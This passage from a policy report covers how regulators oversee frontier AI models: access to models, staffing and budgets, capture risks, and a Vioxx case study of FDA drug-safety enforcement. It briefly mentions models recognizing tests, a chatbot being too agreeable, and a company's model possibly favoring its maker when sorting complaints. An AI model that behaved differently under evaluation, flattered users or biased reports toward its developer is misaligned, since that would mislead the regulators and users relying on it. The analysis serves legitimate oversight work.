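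A regulator therefore needs a way to tell which updates deserve attention. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that every update should have a documented reason, a new evaluation record and an explicit approval, all linked to the version it replaces. With quick access to this log, a regulator could reserve long evaluations for the large changes and spot-check the rest. The regulator would also need the company to keep old versions available, so that it could test them for things nobody thought to check at the time.

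### What governments get now

The EU has the most detailed written commitments. Charnock and colleagues read Measure 3.5 of the Code as requiring signatories to give outside evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and to those versions' chains of thought, for monitoring after release. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most formal evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators must also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results.

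The Code lets companies meet the requirement for "appropriate" access through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't specify what access each involves. Charnock and colleagues think best practice currently means black-box access with versions that don't refuse requests, raw chains of thought and some information about the model. This is their interpretation, based only on public information about what companies provide.

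The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also allows companies to skip outside evaluation if they show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A shortage of evaluators can therefore excuse a company from outside scrutiny.

These rules mainly concern evaluators the company appoints. The AI Office itself receives a safety report before a model's release and updates later. The AI Act lets it demand more. Since August 2026, companies have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to models, according to a reply from Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández quotes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

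The UK AI Security Institute's access under its voluntary agreements has ranged from very good to very poor. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and the US testing center several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' design details, known weaknesses and scores. But the institute had less than a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides what access to give, and in September 2026 the US government showed that it could interrupt the arrangement altogether.

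The US Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of June 2 called for a broader voluntary framework. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", and developers may give the government access to those for up to 30 days before release.

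The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but did not publish it. Most public details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During review, models would be kept in high-security environments, with restrictions on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release rather than early versions.

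Judging by these reports, the framework would supply almost none of the evidence that post-market surveillance needs. It covers the weeks before release, leaves out open models and does not mention usage data. Its benchmark is classified, so state regulators and foreign governments may not learn how a model performed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of policy advocates, asked the president in September to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed the next day that it was still unpublished.

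In June, the US government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again, as Forlini describes. A company aware of this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

In the latest pledges, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also promised internal monitoring teams by that date and minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit. The listed commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, which will largely determine how useful their audits are.

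### The regulator as a target for theft

Companies' main objection to deep access is security. A regulator that held several companies' weights, test results and user conversations would be an attractive target for spies and criminals, and one break-in could expose all of them. Even a list of tests that got past a model's safeguards is dangerous, because attackers could use it to do the same. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could deliberately misuse a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, for example to plan a cyberattack, or unintentionally pass one company's technical secrets to another. They consider leaks unlikely but accept that deeper access increases the danger.

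The usual reply is that the regulator can examine sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would let auditors run any white-box analysis on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model before submitting them to run on the real one. Neither solution is complete, because some results, such as certain combinations of weights and activations, might allow an auditor to reconstruct part of the model. A company would therefore need a way to challenge a request, and somebody independent would have to settle the dispute. In 2024, designing an interface that was thorough, flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

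Examining a model on company premises is simpler than examining it remotely. Auditors would work in a secure room on the company's machines, with no outside connection. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. On-site work takes more staff time than remote work, and the company may be able to see exactly what the auditors test.

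There are legal protections too. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, and the AI Act has its own confidentiality article, which covers what companies send to the AI Office under the Code. Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another. That argument is fair for trade secrets but weaker for theft by a foreign state, which can succeed through a single badly protected computer.

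The security objection is strongest against giving a regulator its own copy of the weights, and few questions about deployed behavior require one. It is weak against usage totals, update logs and incident summaries, which would be little use to a thief. Conversation records and lists of working attacks are harder cases, because a regulator may need them as evidence in court, and the company could alter or delete them if they stay on its premises. A regulator could detect changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The law would still have to require the company to preserve the originals, since a hash can't restore a deleted file.

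## How many staff, with what skills and at what pay

A regulator needs several kinds of staff to make use of its access to a company's models and records.

### The jobs

| Job | Work | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | Builds and runs tests, compares versions, reads transcripts | The regulator has to trust the company's own scores |
| Incident analyst | Codes reports, merges duplicates, sets them against usage figures | Growth in use looks like growth in harm |
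| Security specialist | Protects the regulator's files and judges how well a company guards its weights | Companies have a good reason to refuse access |
| Subject expert, for example in biology or hacking | Judges whether an answer would really help an attacker or hurt a patient | Harmless answers cause alarm and dangerous ones go unnoticed |
| Lawyer | Drafts requests, preserves evidence, defends decisions | The regulator loses in court |
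| Case lead | Knows one company well and coordinates the work on it | Nobody notices when two of the company's answers conflict |

Evaluating a model takes more work than running a standard test and recording the score. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of the US testing center's work, notes that a model's results depend heavily on its *scaffolding*, the tools and instructions around it. Evaluators have to try several setups to find out what the model can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it really solved a problem, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

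### The EU AI Office's figures

Published staff numbers for the EU AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. The whole office had more than 140 people in June 2026, according to the Commission's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models. Most of that unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

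A few weeks later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The *New York Times* counted about 40 in the safety unit in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The unit therefore had roughly 40 people throughout, and the small differences may come from vacancies or different definitions of staff.

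The most useful figure for enforcement is the combined staff of the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which is 71 according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported on July 31 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis writes that the Commission expects about 40 posts to become available across the two units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, in which case most of the new staff had not started work when enforcement began on August 2. If the Commission fills all the posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people.

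The office has missed a hiring target before. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Half a year after that deadline, it had a little over 140 staff instead of about 160.

Meanwhile, the EU AI Office's duties have grown. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a package of amendments to EU digital law also puts the office in charge of AI products whose maker built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. The office would so supervise ChatGPT as well as the models behind it.

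### The British and American testing centers

The UK AI Security Institute employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. More recent evidence of its size is indirect and comes from comparisons with the US testing center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, reports that the British institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, ABC News put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the institute's.

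The sixfold and eightfold ratios differ because they use different American funding figures. Congress gave the US center $10 million for 2026, and a $10 million loan spread over two years brings its funding for the year to about $15 million. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the British institute probably spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. If it still has 250 people, that is roughly $320,000 to $360,000 per person, including computing and overheads, and the US center would have fewer than about 83 people.

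A small center can still have skilled staff. Transformer describes the US center as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. But OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. These documents are an imperfect record of who found what, because the companies write them.

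The US center has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Reports of the order prompted Senator Budd to send his *CAISI Letter* (2026) to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had already invited both men to help manage the center, according to an October report summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The report also said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the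 two men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders cannot check for interference while the center publishes nothing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies.

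### What a budget buys

IFP's cost model makes it possible to translate the proposed budgets for the US center into staff. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that total another 10% for contracts and 8% for computing:

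$$\$350{,}000\times 1.10\times 1.18\approx \$454{,}000\text{ per person.}$$

Dividing each budget by this amount gives a rough headcount:

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Funding for 2026, including half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" center, with basic tests and few secondary duties | 57 |
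| $28 million | The administration's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center, able to do everything the government has assigned it | 185 |
| $100 million | Amendment that its sponsor withdrew | 220 |

The 2027 request comes from NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), and IFP puts it at $27 million. The headcounts at the bottom of the table are probably too low, because IFP applies one high salary to everyone, including administrators, and because the center may also borrow staff from other agencies.

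Two of IFP's assumptions could make the larger budgets too small. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, freeing the engineers who build them for other work. This seems optimistic because models can recognize tests and providers change their models several times a year. IFP also budgets a modest amount for computing, less than $6 million of the $84 million, although testing an agent may require many runs that each last hours.

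Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill, also sponsored the $100 million amendment. He called the bill's $20 million a year insufficient, but conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

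### New York's fees

New York has a steadier source of money. The new office in its Department of Financial Services will charge large frontier developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer that does not pay can owe $1,000 for each day of delay on top of the fee.

Funding the office would cost developers little. If it hired 20 people (a number invented for illustration) at IFP's full cost of $454,000 each, and six developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.5 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The office, still unnamed when Davis Polk described it, will handle incident reports and review developers' filings and risk assessments. It can also write regulations.

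Paying the regulator could give AI companies some influence over it, as with the fees that banks and drug companies pay their regulators. The risk is smaller when the fee is compulsory, because a company cannot withhold it in protest.

### A worked estimate

Bank supervision offers a starting point for estimating how many people an AI regulator needs. A team of 15 to 20 for each of six frontier developers would come to 90 to 120 people. The New York Fed had slightly more people per firm in 2014, counting specialists.

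Those teams would need a shared laboratory. Suppose each developer makes five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and the regulator tests each update for four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. If each test takes five evaluators 20 working days, and a person works 220 days a year, the laboratory needs

$$\frac{6\times 5\times 4\times 5\times 20}{220}\approx 55\text{ people.}$$

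Staff would also need to read incident reports. At two hours per report, 20,000 reports a year would take 40,000 hours, or 25 people working 1,600 hours each. That brings the total to 170 to 200 people, not counting managers and support staff.

This happens to be close to both of the main proposals for the EU. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units should have at least 200 between them. The agreement is weak evidence for either, since nobody knows how many reports will arrive or how many updates will need a full test. Changing those assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

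| | Lean | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| People per company team | 8 | 15–20 | 15–20 |
| Updates tested in full each year | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Incident reports a year | 4,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Company teams | 48 | 90–120 | 150–200 |
| Laboratory | 18 | 55 | 91 |
| Incident desk | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 71 | 170–200 | 266–316 |

The lean total happens to equal the current staff of the two EU units. The 71 people in Brussels also have work that the estimate leaves out, such as supervising AI products and checking that providers respect copyright. Still, the match suggests that the EU could watch six companies closely now if it tested only the biggest changes and received few incident reports.

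The comparison with banks could overstate or understate the staff an AI regulator needs. The largest banks have far more employees and business lines than most AI developers, so a team of 15 may be generous. But banks have more than one supervisor, and the Fed's teams use measures of risk that examiners have refined for decades, while an AI regulator must develop many of its measures as it supervises. Small teams also have little time for unexpected problems. If detailed investigations took about 30% of staff time, as at the New York Fed, a team of 15 to 20 would have the equivalent of five or six people for them.

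The proposals also differ in urgency. Pour Demain's target would require the two EU units to grow from 71 people in mid-2026 to 160 in 2030, a net gain of about 22 a year. That is slightly faster than the recent growth of the whole AI Office, which added only about 15 people between autumn 2025 and June 2026. Voss wanted 200 without a long delay, and he named that figure before the office took on its extra duties. Even with all the posts for 2027 filled, the units would be about 90 people short of 200.

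Sharing test results could reduce the total number of staff needed, because the British, American and European laboratories often examine the same models. But that depends on whether governments are willing to share, and the US center has stopped publishing its results. Each regulator would still need its own case leads and lawyers.

### Why posts stay empty

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Recent AI Office vacancies offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, according to Transformer. Technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year in pay and shares. The top AI Office salary is good by European standards and reasonable for an academic, so the office can compete for staff with universities more easily than with OpenAI. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer an exceptional candidate more, whereas the UK institute has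 been able to pay above normal civil service rates.

Pay is not always the deciding factor. By autumn 2025, the EU safety unit had hired one researcher each from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. Some people accept lower pay for work they consider important, or for a view of several companies that no single employer could give them. A regulator can probably hire some excellent people this way, but planning on finding 100 would be risky.

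Nationality rules further limit whom regulators can hire. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that there is also an implicit political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that many European specialists have left for the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. NIST says the US center requires American citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. The UK institute says it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs.

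Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The post was still empty in autumn 2025, but Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by the end of July 2026.

Slow hiring matters more when people do not stay long. If a job takes $h$ months to fill and the average person then stays for $s$ months, the share of time it stands empty is

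$$\frac{h}{s+h}.$$

If a post takes six months to fill and staff stay two years on average, a fifth of posts are empty at any time, or 24 in an office of 120. If staff stayed four years on average, about 13 would be empty. Cutting the hiring time to three months would have the same effect, and may be easier than persuading people to stay twice as long.

The UK institute had an advantage here because its founders set it up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK institute in 2025, so public bodies are competing for staff with one another as well as with the companies.

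### Moves between regulators and companies

Many of the people best qualified to oversee a frontier developer have worked for one or could easily join one. This increases the risk of regulatory capture. Officials may come to see things a company's way, as bank supervisors sometimes do, or be lenient with it because they hope for a well-paid job there.

Evidence from banking complicates the idea that officials are lenient in order to get jobs later. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, traced the careers of US federal and state bank regulators through a large sample of public résumés. It compared two explanations for why regulators move to banks. If banks reward lenient officials with jobs, more officials should leave for banks when enforcement is light. If banks hire officials for their knowledge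 of the rules, banks should want more of them when enforcement is strict, because that knowledge is then more valuable.

The pattern fitted the second explanation better. When enforcement in a state was intense, more people moved into and out of regulatory jobs, though departures rose much less. This is reassuring about the crudest kind of bargain, but data on worker flows don't show how a particular examiner treated a future employer. Officials who may later be hired for their knowledge also have a reason to favor complicated rules. And résumés don't identify officials who stayed in their jobs but came to see things the bank's way.

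Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also found that regulators lost more people to the private sector during booms, and that stays in regulatory jobs had become shorter, especially for the better educated. Losing staff is probably a more pressing problem for AI regulators than favoritism toward developers. Frontier developers are competing hard for specialists, and a regulator can lose the expertise to judge those companies long before favoritism becomes a problem.

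A common safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for a company they supervised. It weakens the financial motive for leniency but makes the job less attractive to people who expect to return to industry, and AI regulators are already short of applicants. A reasonable compromise would limit long bans to case leads and senior officials, who can influence decisions about a company, and let test engineers take such jobs sooner. Rotating case leads among the companies they supervise, as the Fed does, would help keep them from getting too close to any one company.

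Excluding anyone with industry experience would deprive regulators of too much expertise. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The US center lost a director with recent experience inside a frontier developer when the White House removed Burns, a decision that Transformer attributed partly to the White House's hostility to Anthropic.

### AI tools and the people who check them

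AI could do some of the work counted in the estimate. Language models can already write test code, summarize company documents and sort incident reports. But regulators may be slow to adopt such tools. In October 2026, a group of outside advisers urged the European Commission to appoint AI officers across its departments by mid-2027 and to run trials in two or three of them by the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The group said any efficiency gains would depend on administrative changes.

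The possible savings in staff time are easiest to see at the incident desk. Suppose software sorts the 20,000 reports and flags 1,000 as possibly serious. Staff read all the flagged reports and a random 1,000 of the others. At two hours per report, this takes 2.5 people instead of the 25 needed to read every report.

But the check is weaker than it looks. If none of the 1,000 sampled reports is serious, the rule of three still allows a rate of 3 in 1,000, or as many as 57 serious cases among the 19,000. To be 95% sure that the software had missed no more than five, staff would have to read a share $f$ of the discarded reports large enough that six missed cases would probably not all escape them:

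$$(1-f)^6=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx 0.39.$$

That is about 7,500 reports. The desk would then need between 10 and 11 people, so more than a third of the saving would disappear.

Staff can check the software with less work by planting known serious cases among the reports and counting how many it catches. If it catches all 300 planted cases, its miss rate for similar cases is probably below 1%. But staff can plant only the kinds of harm they already know about. Before April 2025, few people would have thought to plant a report of a chatbot that was too agreeable. Someone with experience therefore has to keep reading a random selection of ordinary reports.

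Many of the best tools also come from the companies under supervision. If a regulator used OpenAI's model to sort complaints about OpenAI, a bias in the company's favor would be hard to detect. Sending a rival's confidential files to OpenAI's servers would be worse. The regulator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, or give the same reports to models from two companies and have people read the cases where the models disagree. Both models can still make the same mistake, particularly if their training data is similar.

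AI agents could probably run many more laboratory tests than 55 people could alone. Staff would then spend more of their time deciding what to test and checking whether surprising results are real. Case leads and lawyers would be harder to replace, because they question the company's managers and have to defend the regulator's decisions. AI tools are therefore a good reason to hire fewer people for routine sorting, but they increase the need for experienced staff who can tell when the tools are wrong.

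## How thin capacity shaped drug safety enforcement

From 2000 to 2004, the FDA had evidence that the painkiller Vioxx might cause heart attacks, but the drug stayed on sale until its maker withdrew it. The agency had far fewer staff monitoring drugs already on the market than approving new ones. It also lacked some legal powers, and its managers sometimes resisted their own safety staff.

### Vioxx from approval to withdrawal

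Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers such as naproxen. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which approved Vioxx, told a Senate committee that about 5,000 patients had taken the drug before approval without an increase in heart attacks or strokes (Kweder, 2004, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*). David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, disagreed at the same hearing, saying that one of Merck's early trials had found nearly seven times the risk of a heart attack (Graham, 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

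| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves Vioxx after a six-month priority review |
| March 2000 | Merck completes VIGOR, a large trial comparing Vioxx with naproxen |
| June 2000 | Merck gives the results to the FDA |
| February 2001 | The FDA's outside advisers discuss them |
| August 2001 | The FDA begins to fund part of a study of patient records at Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan |
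| April 11, 2002 | The label changes |
| August 2004 | Graham presents results from the Kaiser study |
| September 30, 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx |

The dates for VIGOR and the label come from Grassley (2004), the senator who led the hearing.

In the VIGOR trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either a high dose of Vioxx or naproxen, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. The Vioxx group had roughly half as many serious stomach and gut problems as the naproxen group. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients. With about 4,000 people in each group, that is roughly 20 heart attacks compared with 4.

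The trial had no placebo group, because those patients would have gone without pain relief. Either Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does, and Merck favored the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent

$$1-\frac{0.1}{0.5}=80\%$$

of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But with only about 4 heart attacks in one group, the true difference could have been much smaller than the trial suggested, and naproxen could then have explained more of it.

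The 2002 label described the heart attacks and advised against long-term use of the high dose. It also cited a trial in Alzheimer's patients that had found no extra risk compared with a placebo after 14 months. Graham objected that the FDA had left the heart risk out of the "Warnings" section, and said the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

The trial that ended sales of Vioxx compared it with a placebo in people at risk of colon polyps. From 18 months on, people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes, and because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. Kweder credited the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". But by Kweder's own account, Merck had begun the trials to explore new uses for the drug, and the FDA's role was to make sure they tracked heart problems carefully.

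### What the FDA did not know, could not compel and did not decide

In 2001, the FDA's safety staff analyzed reports of heart problems among Vioxx users but could not establish a cause. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains why. Many people who took Vioxx for arthritis were old, and many old people have heart attacks anyway. Side effect reports are more useful for rare conditions such as liver failure. A study of Kaiser Permanente patient records got around this problem, but it took nearly three years.

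Other records might have given an answer sooner. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used records from British family doctors to identify 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure between 1999 and 2004. One analysis compared them with 10,745 similar users who had none of these events. The other compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people.

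The second method detected the risk with two years of data, by about May 2001, and estimated it at 3.9 times the normal risk (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.3). The comparison between patients needed three years of data and found a 46% increase. VIGOR had already prompted concern by then, so the British records would mainly have helped to test the claim that naproxen explained the difference.

The early estimate is probably too high. Use of Vioxx was growing quickly, so patients would have been more likely to have a prescription in recent months than in earlier ones even if the drug were harmless. Over the full five years, the same method gave a ratio of only 1.8. Moslemzadeh and colleagues also knew which drug and harm to look for.

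The FDA could withdraw a drug's approval, but its legal powers short of that were weak. It had no explicit power to order a new warning or restrict distribution, so it negotiated with the manufacturer. It could demand new studies of a drug already on sale only in narrow circumstances, such as when doctors lacked information on its use in children. GAO counted ten withdrawals for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006, all voluntary. The government had used its power to suspend a drug immediately only once, in 1977. Bank supervisors had a similar problem when closing a bank was almost their only penalty.

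By 2004 the FDA had more evidence on Vioxx but no plan to act on it. Graham concluded from the Kaiser data that doctors should not prescribe the high dose at all. He testified that the head of the Office of New Drugs suggested he change this conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. Kweder replied that the label already limited the high dose, that the data did not support a complete ban, and that Graham had revised the text voluntarily.

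According to Graham, senior managers at a September 22 meeting saw no remaining Vioxx safety problem. Merck withdrew the drug eight days later. More staff and money might have produced the Kaiser results sooner, but the officials with the power to act doubted the results when they arrived.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

| Estimate for the United States | Basis |
|---|---|
| 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, 1999–2003 | Risks from the Kaiser study, applied to 92.8 million prescriptions |
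| 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | Risks from two Merck trials, VIGOR and the polyp trial |
| Up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes | An estimate by the cardiologist Eric Topol, as Graham reported it |

The prescription figure comes from PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). Graham called the lowest estimate extremely conservative and preferred the middle one. He said 30% to 40% of the people in that middle estimate had probably died. That would be about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. BioSpace's *Vioxx May Have Caused 140,000 Heart Attacks, FDA Scientist Says* attributes the middle range to the Kaiser study, but Graham testified that it did not depend on that study at all.

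Merck called Graham's estimate speculative and said that only a case-by-case review could determine what caused a patient's heart attack, according to CBS News. Usually, no one can tell which heart attacks a drug caused, but comparing groups of patients can show how many extra ones occurred. The weak point of these estimates is the assumption that the risk in a trial or one health plan applied to everyone else who took the drug.

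Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential worldwide total of 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events, based on multiplying more than 80 million users by the 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in the polyp trial. This estimate is probably far too high, because the trial's excess appeared after 18 months and many patients took the painkiller for much less time.

The FDA's delay caused less harm than the drug did in total. If the 27,785 cases were spread evenly from May 1999 through 2003, about 11,000 fell in the 22 months between the FDA's receipt of VIGOR and the new label. An earlier label would have prevented only a fraction of those, especially if Graham was right that the new label did not change prescribing.

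### What two reviews found in 2006

The GAO published its review in March 2006. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, released its own review that September, later published as *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007).

| Fiscal year 2005 | Office of New Drugs | Office of Drug Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 715 | 106 |
| Spending | $110.6 million | $26.9 million |
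| Power to act on a drug already on sale | Yes | No, only to advise |

The staff figures somewhat overstate the imbalance, because the Office of New Drugs also worked on safety. The FDA estimated that the office spent 51% of its time on safety before or after approval. In 2004, the whole drug center had the equivalent of 700 full-time staff working on safety before approval and 393 afterward, according to the Institute of Medicine.

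The unit that did most of the investigative work had 47 people. It completed about 600 analyses in fiscal year 2004, or around 13 per person. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drugs, requested 71% of these analyses. The unit started only 7% on its own initiative, and that share was falling.

The FDA had little money for outside data. It spent less than $1 million a year on agreements that gave it access to patient records, while a single long-term safety trial could cost $3 million to $7 million. The Institute of Medicine wanted at least $10 million a year for record studies, enough to investigate about ten suspected risks, and suggested that $60 million would be better.

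Some of the problems were managerial. The Office of Drug Safety and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. The FDA had no set criteria for choosing between a label change, a stronger warning and a withdrawal. GAO asked for a summary of the safety actions that the office's staff had recommended in 2004, but the office could not provide one because it had not tracked them. Some staff said their analyses disappeared into a "black hole" at the Office of New Drugs.

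Both reviews also criticized the FDA's limited authority. Manufacturers often promised to run studies after approval, but GAO cites an estimate that they completed only 24% of them between 1991 and 2003. The FDA could not fine a company for failing to finish a study. The Institute of Medicine asked Congress to let the agency require studies and warnings, limit distribution, and fine companies that did not comply. It also wanted the approval and safety offices to share authority over drugs already on sale.

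### Staff, law and reluctance

GAO's cases make it possible to see which weakness mattered most for particular drugs:

| Drug | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | The FDA took years to get good data, then doubted the result | Staff and money at first, reluctance later |
| Protopic and Elidel, eczema creams | The FDA tried for several years to get long-term studies of a possible cancer risk | Law |
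| Bextra, a painkiller | Safety staff recommended a boxed warning about severe skin reactions, and the approving office took about five months to agree | Reluctance, with no criteria to settle the dispute |
| Propulsid, a heartburn drug | Some staff wanted to begin withdrawal, but the FDA chose more label changes | Reluctance |
| Antidepressants for children | Managers stopped a safety scientist from presenting an analysis of suicidal behavior to advisers | Reluctance |

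FDA-funded researchers later found that a stronger warning for Propulsid in 1998 had not significantly reduced its use by patients for whom it was dangerous. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2000. In the antidepressant case, the Office of New Drugs thought the drug companies had classified suicidal events inconsistently and asked outside experts to check. The FDA requested boxed warnings in October 2004, eight months after the meeting. Two senior officials told GAO that barring the scientist had been a mistake.

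These delays can fairly be called reluctance, but the safety staff may not always have been right. When they recommended withdrawing the arthritis drug Arava in 2002, their colleagues argued that some of the supposed cases of liver failure had other causes. GAO did not judge the science, and it warned that its case studies do not represent all the FDA's decisions.

A shortage of money can also make an agency more reluctant to act. Graham argued that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone was 95% certain that it was not, and that such proof often required studies too large to carry out. If managers demand strong proof and the safety office cannot afford to produce it, the agency usually waits. More analysts would help such an agency, but so would a rule allowing it to warn people on weaker evidence.

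### User fees and approval deadlines

The imbalance between the two offices came partly from an earlier staff shortage. By the early 1990s patients, especially those with AIDS, were demanding faster access to new drugs, and manufacturers wanted to sell them sooner. The FDA blamed its delays on having too few people and computers. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers.

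In exchange, the agency accepted deadlines. By 2008, it aimed to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within 10 months and 90% of priority ones within six, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*. Money from industry largely fixed the shortage on the approval side, where average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

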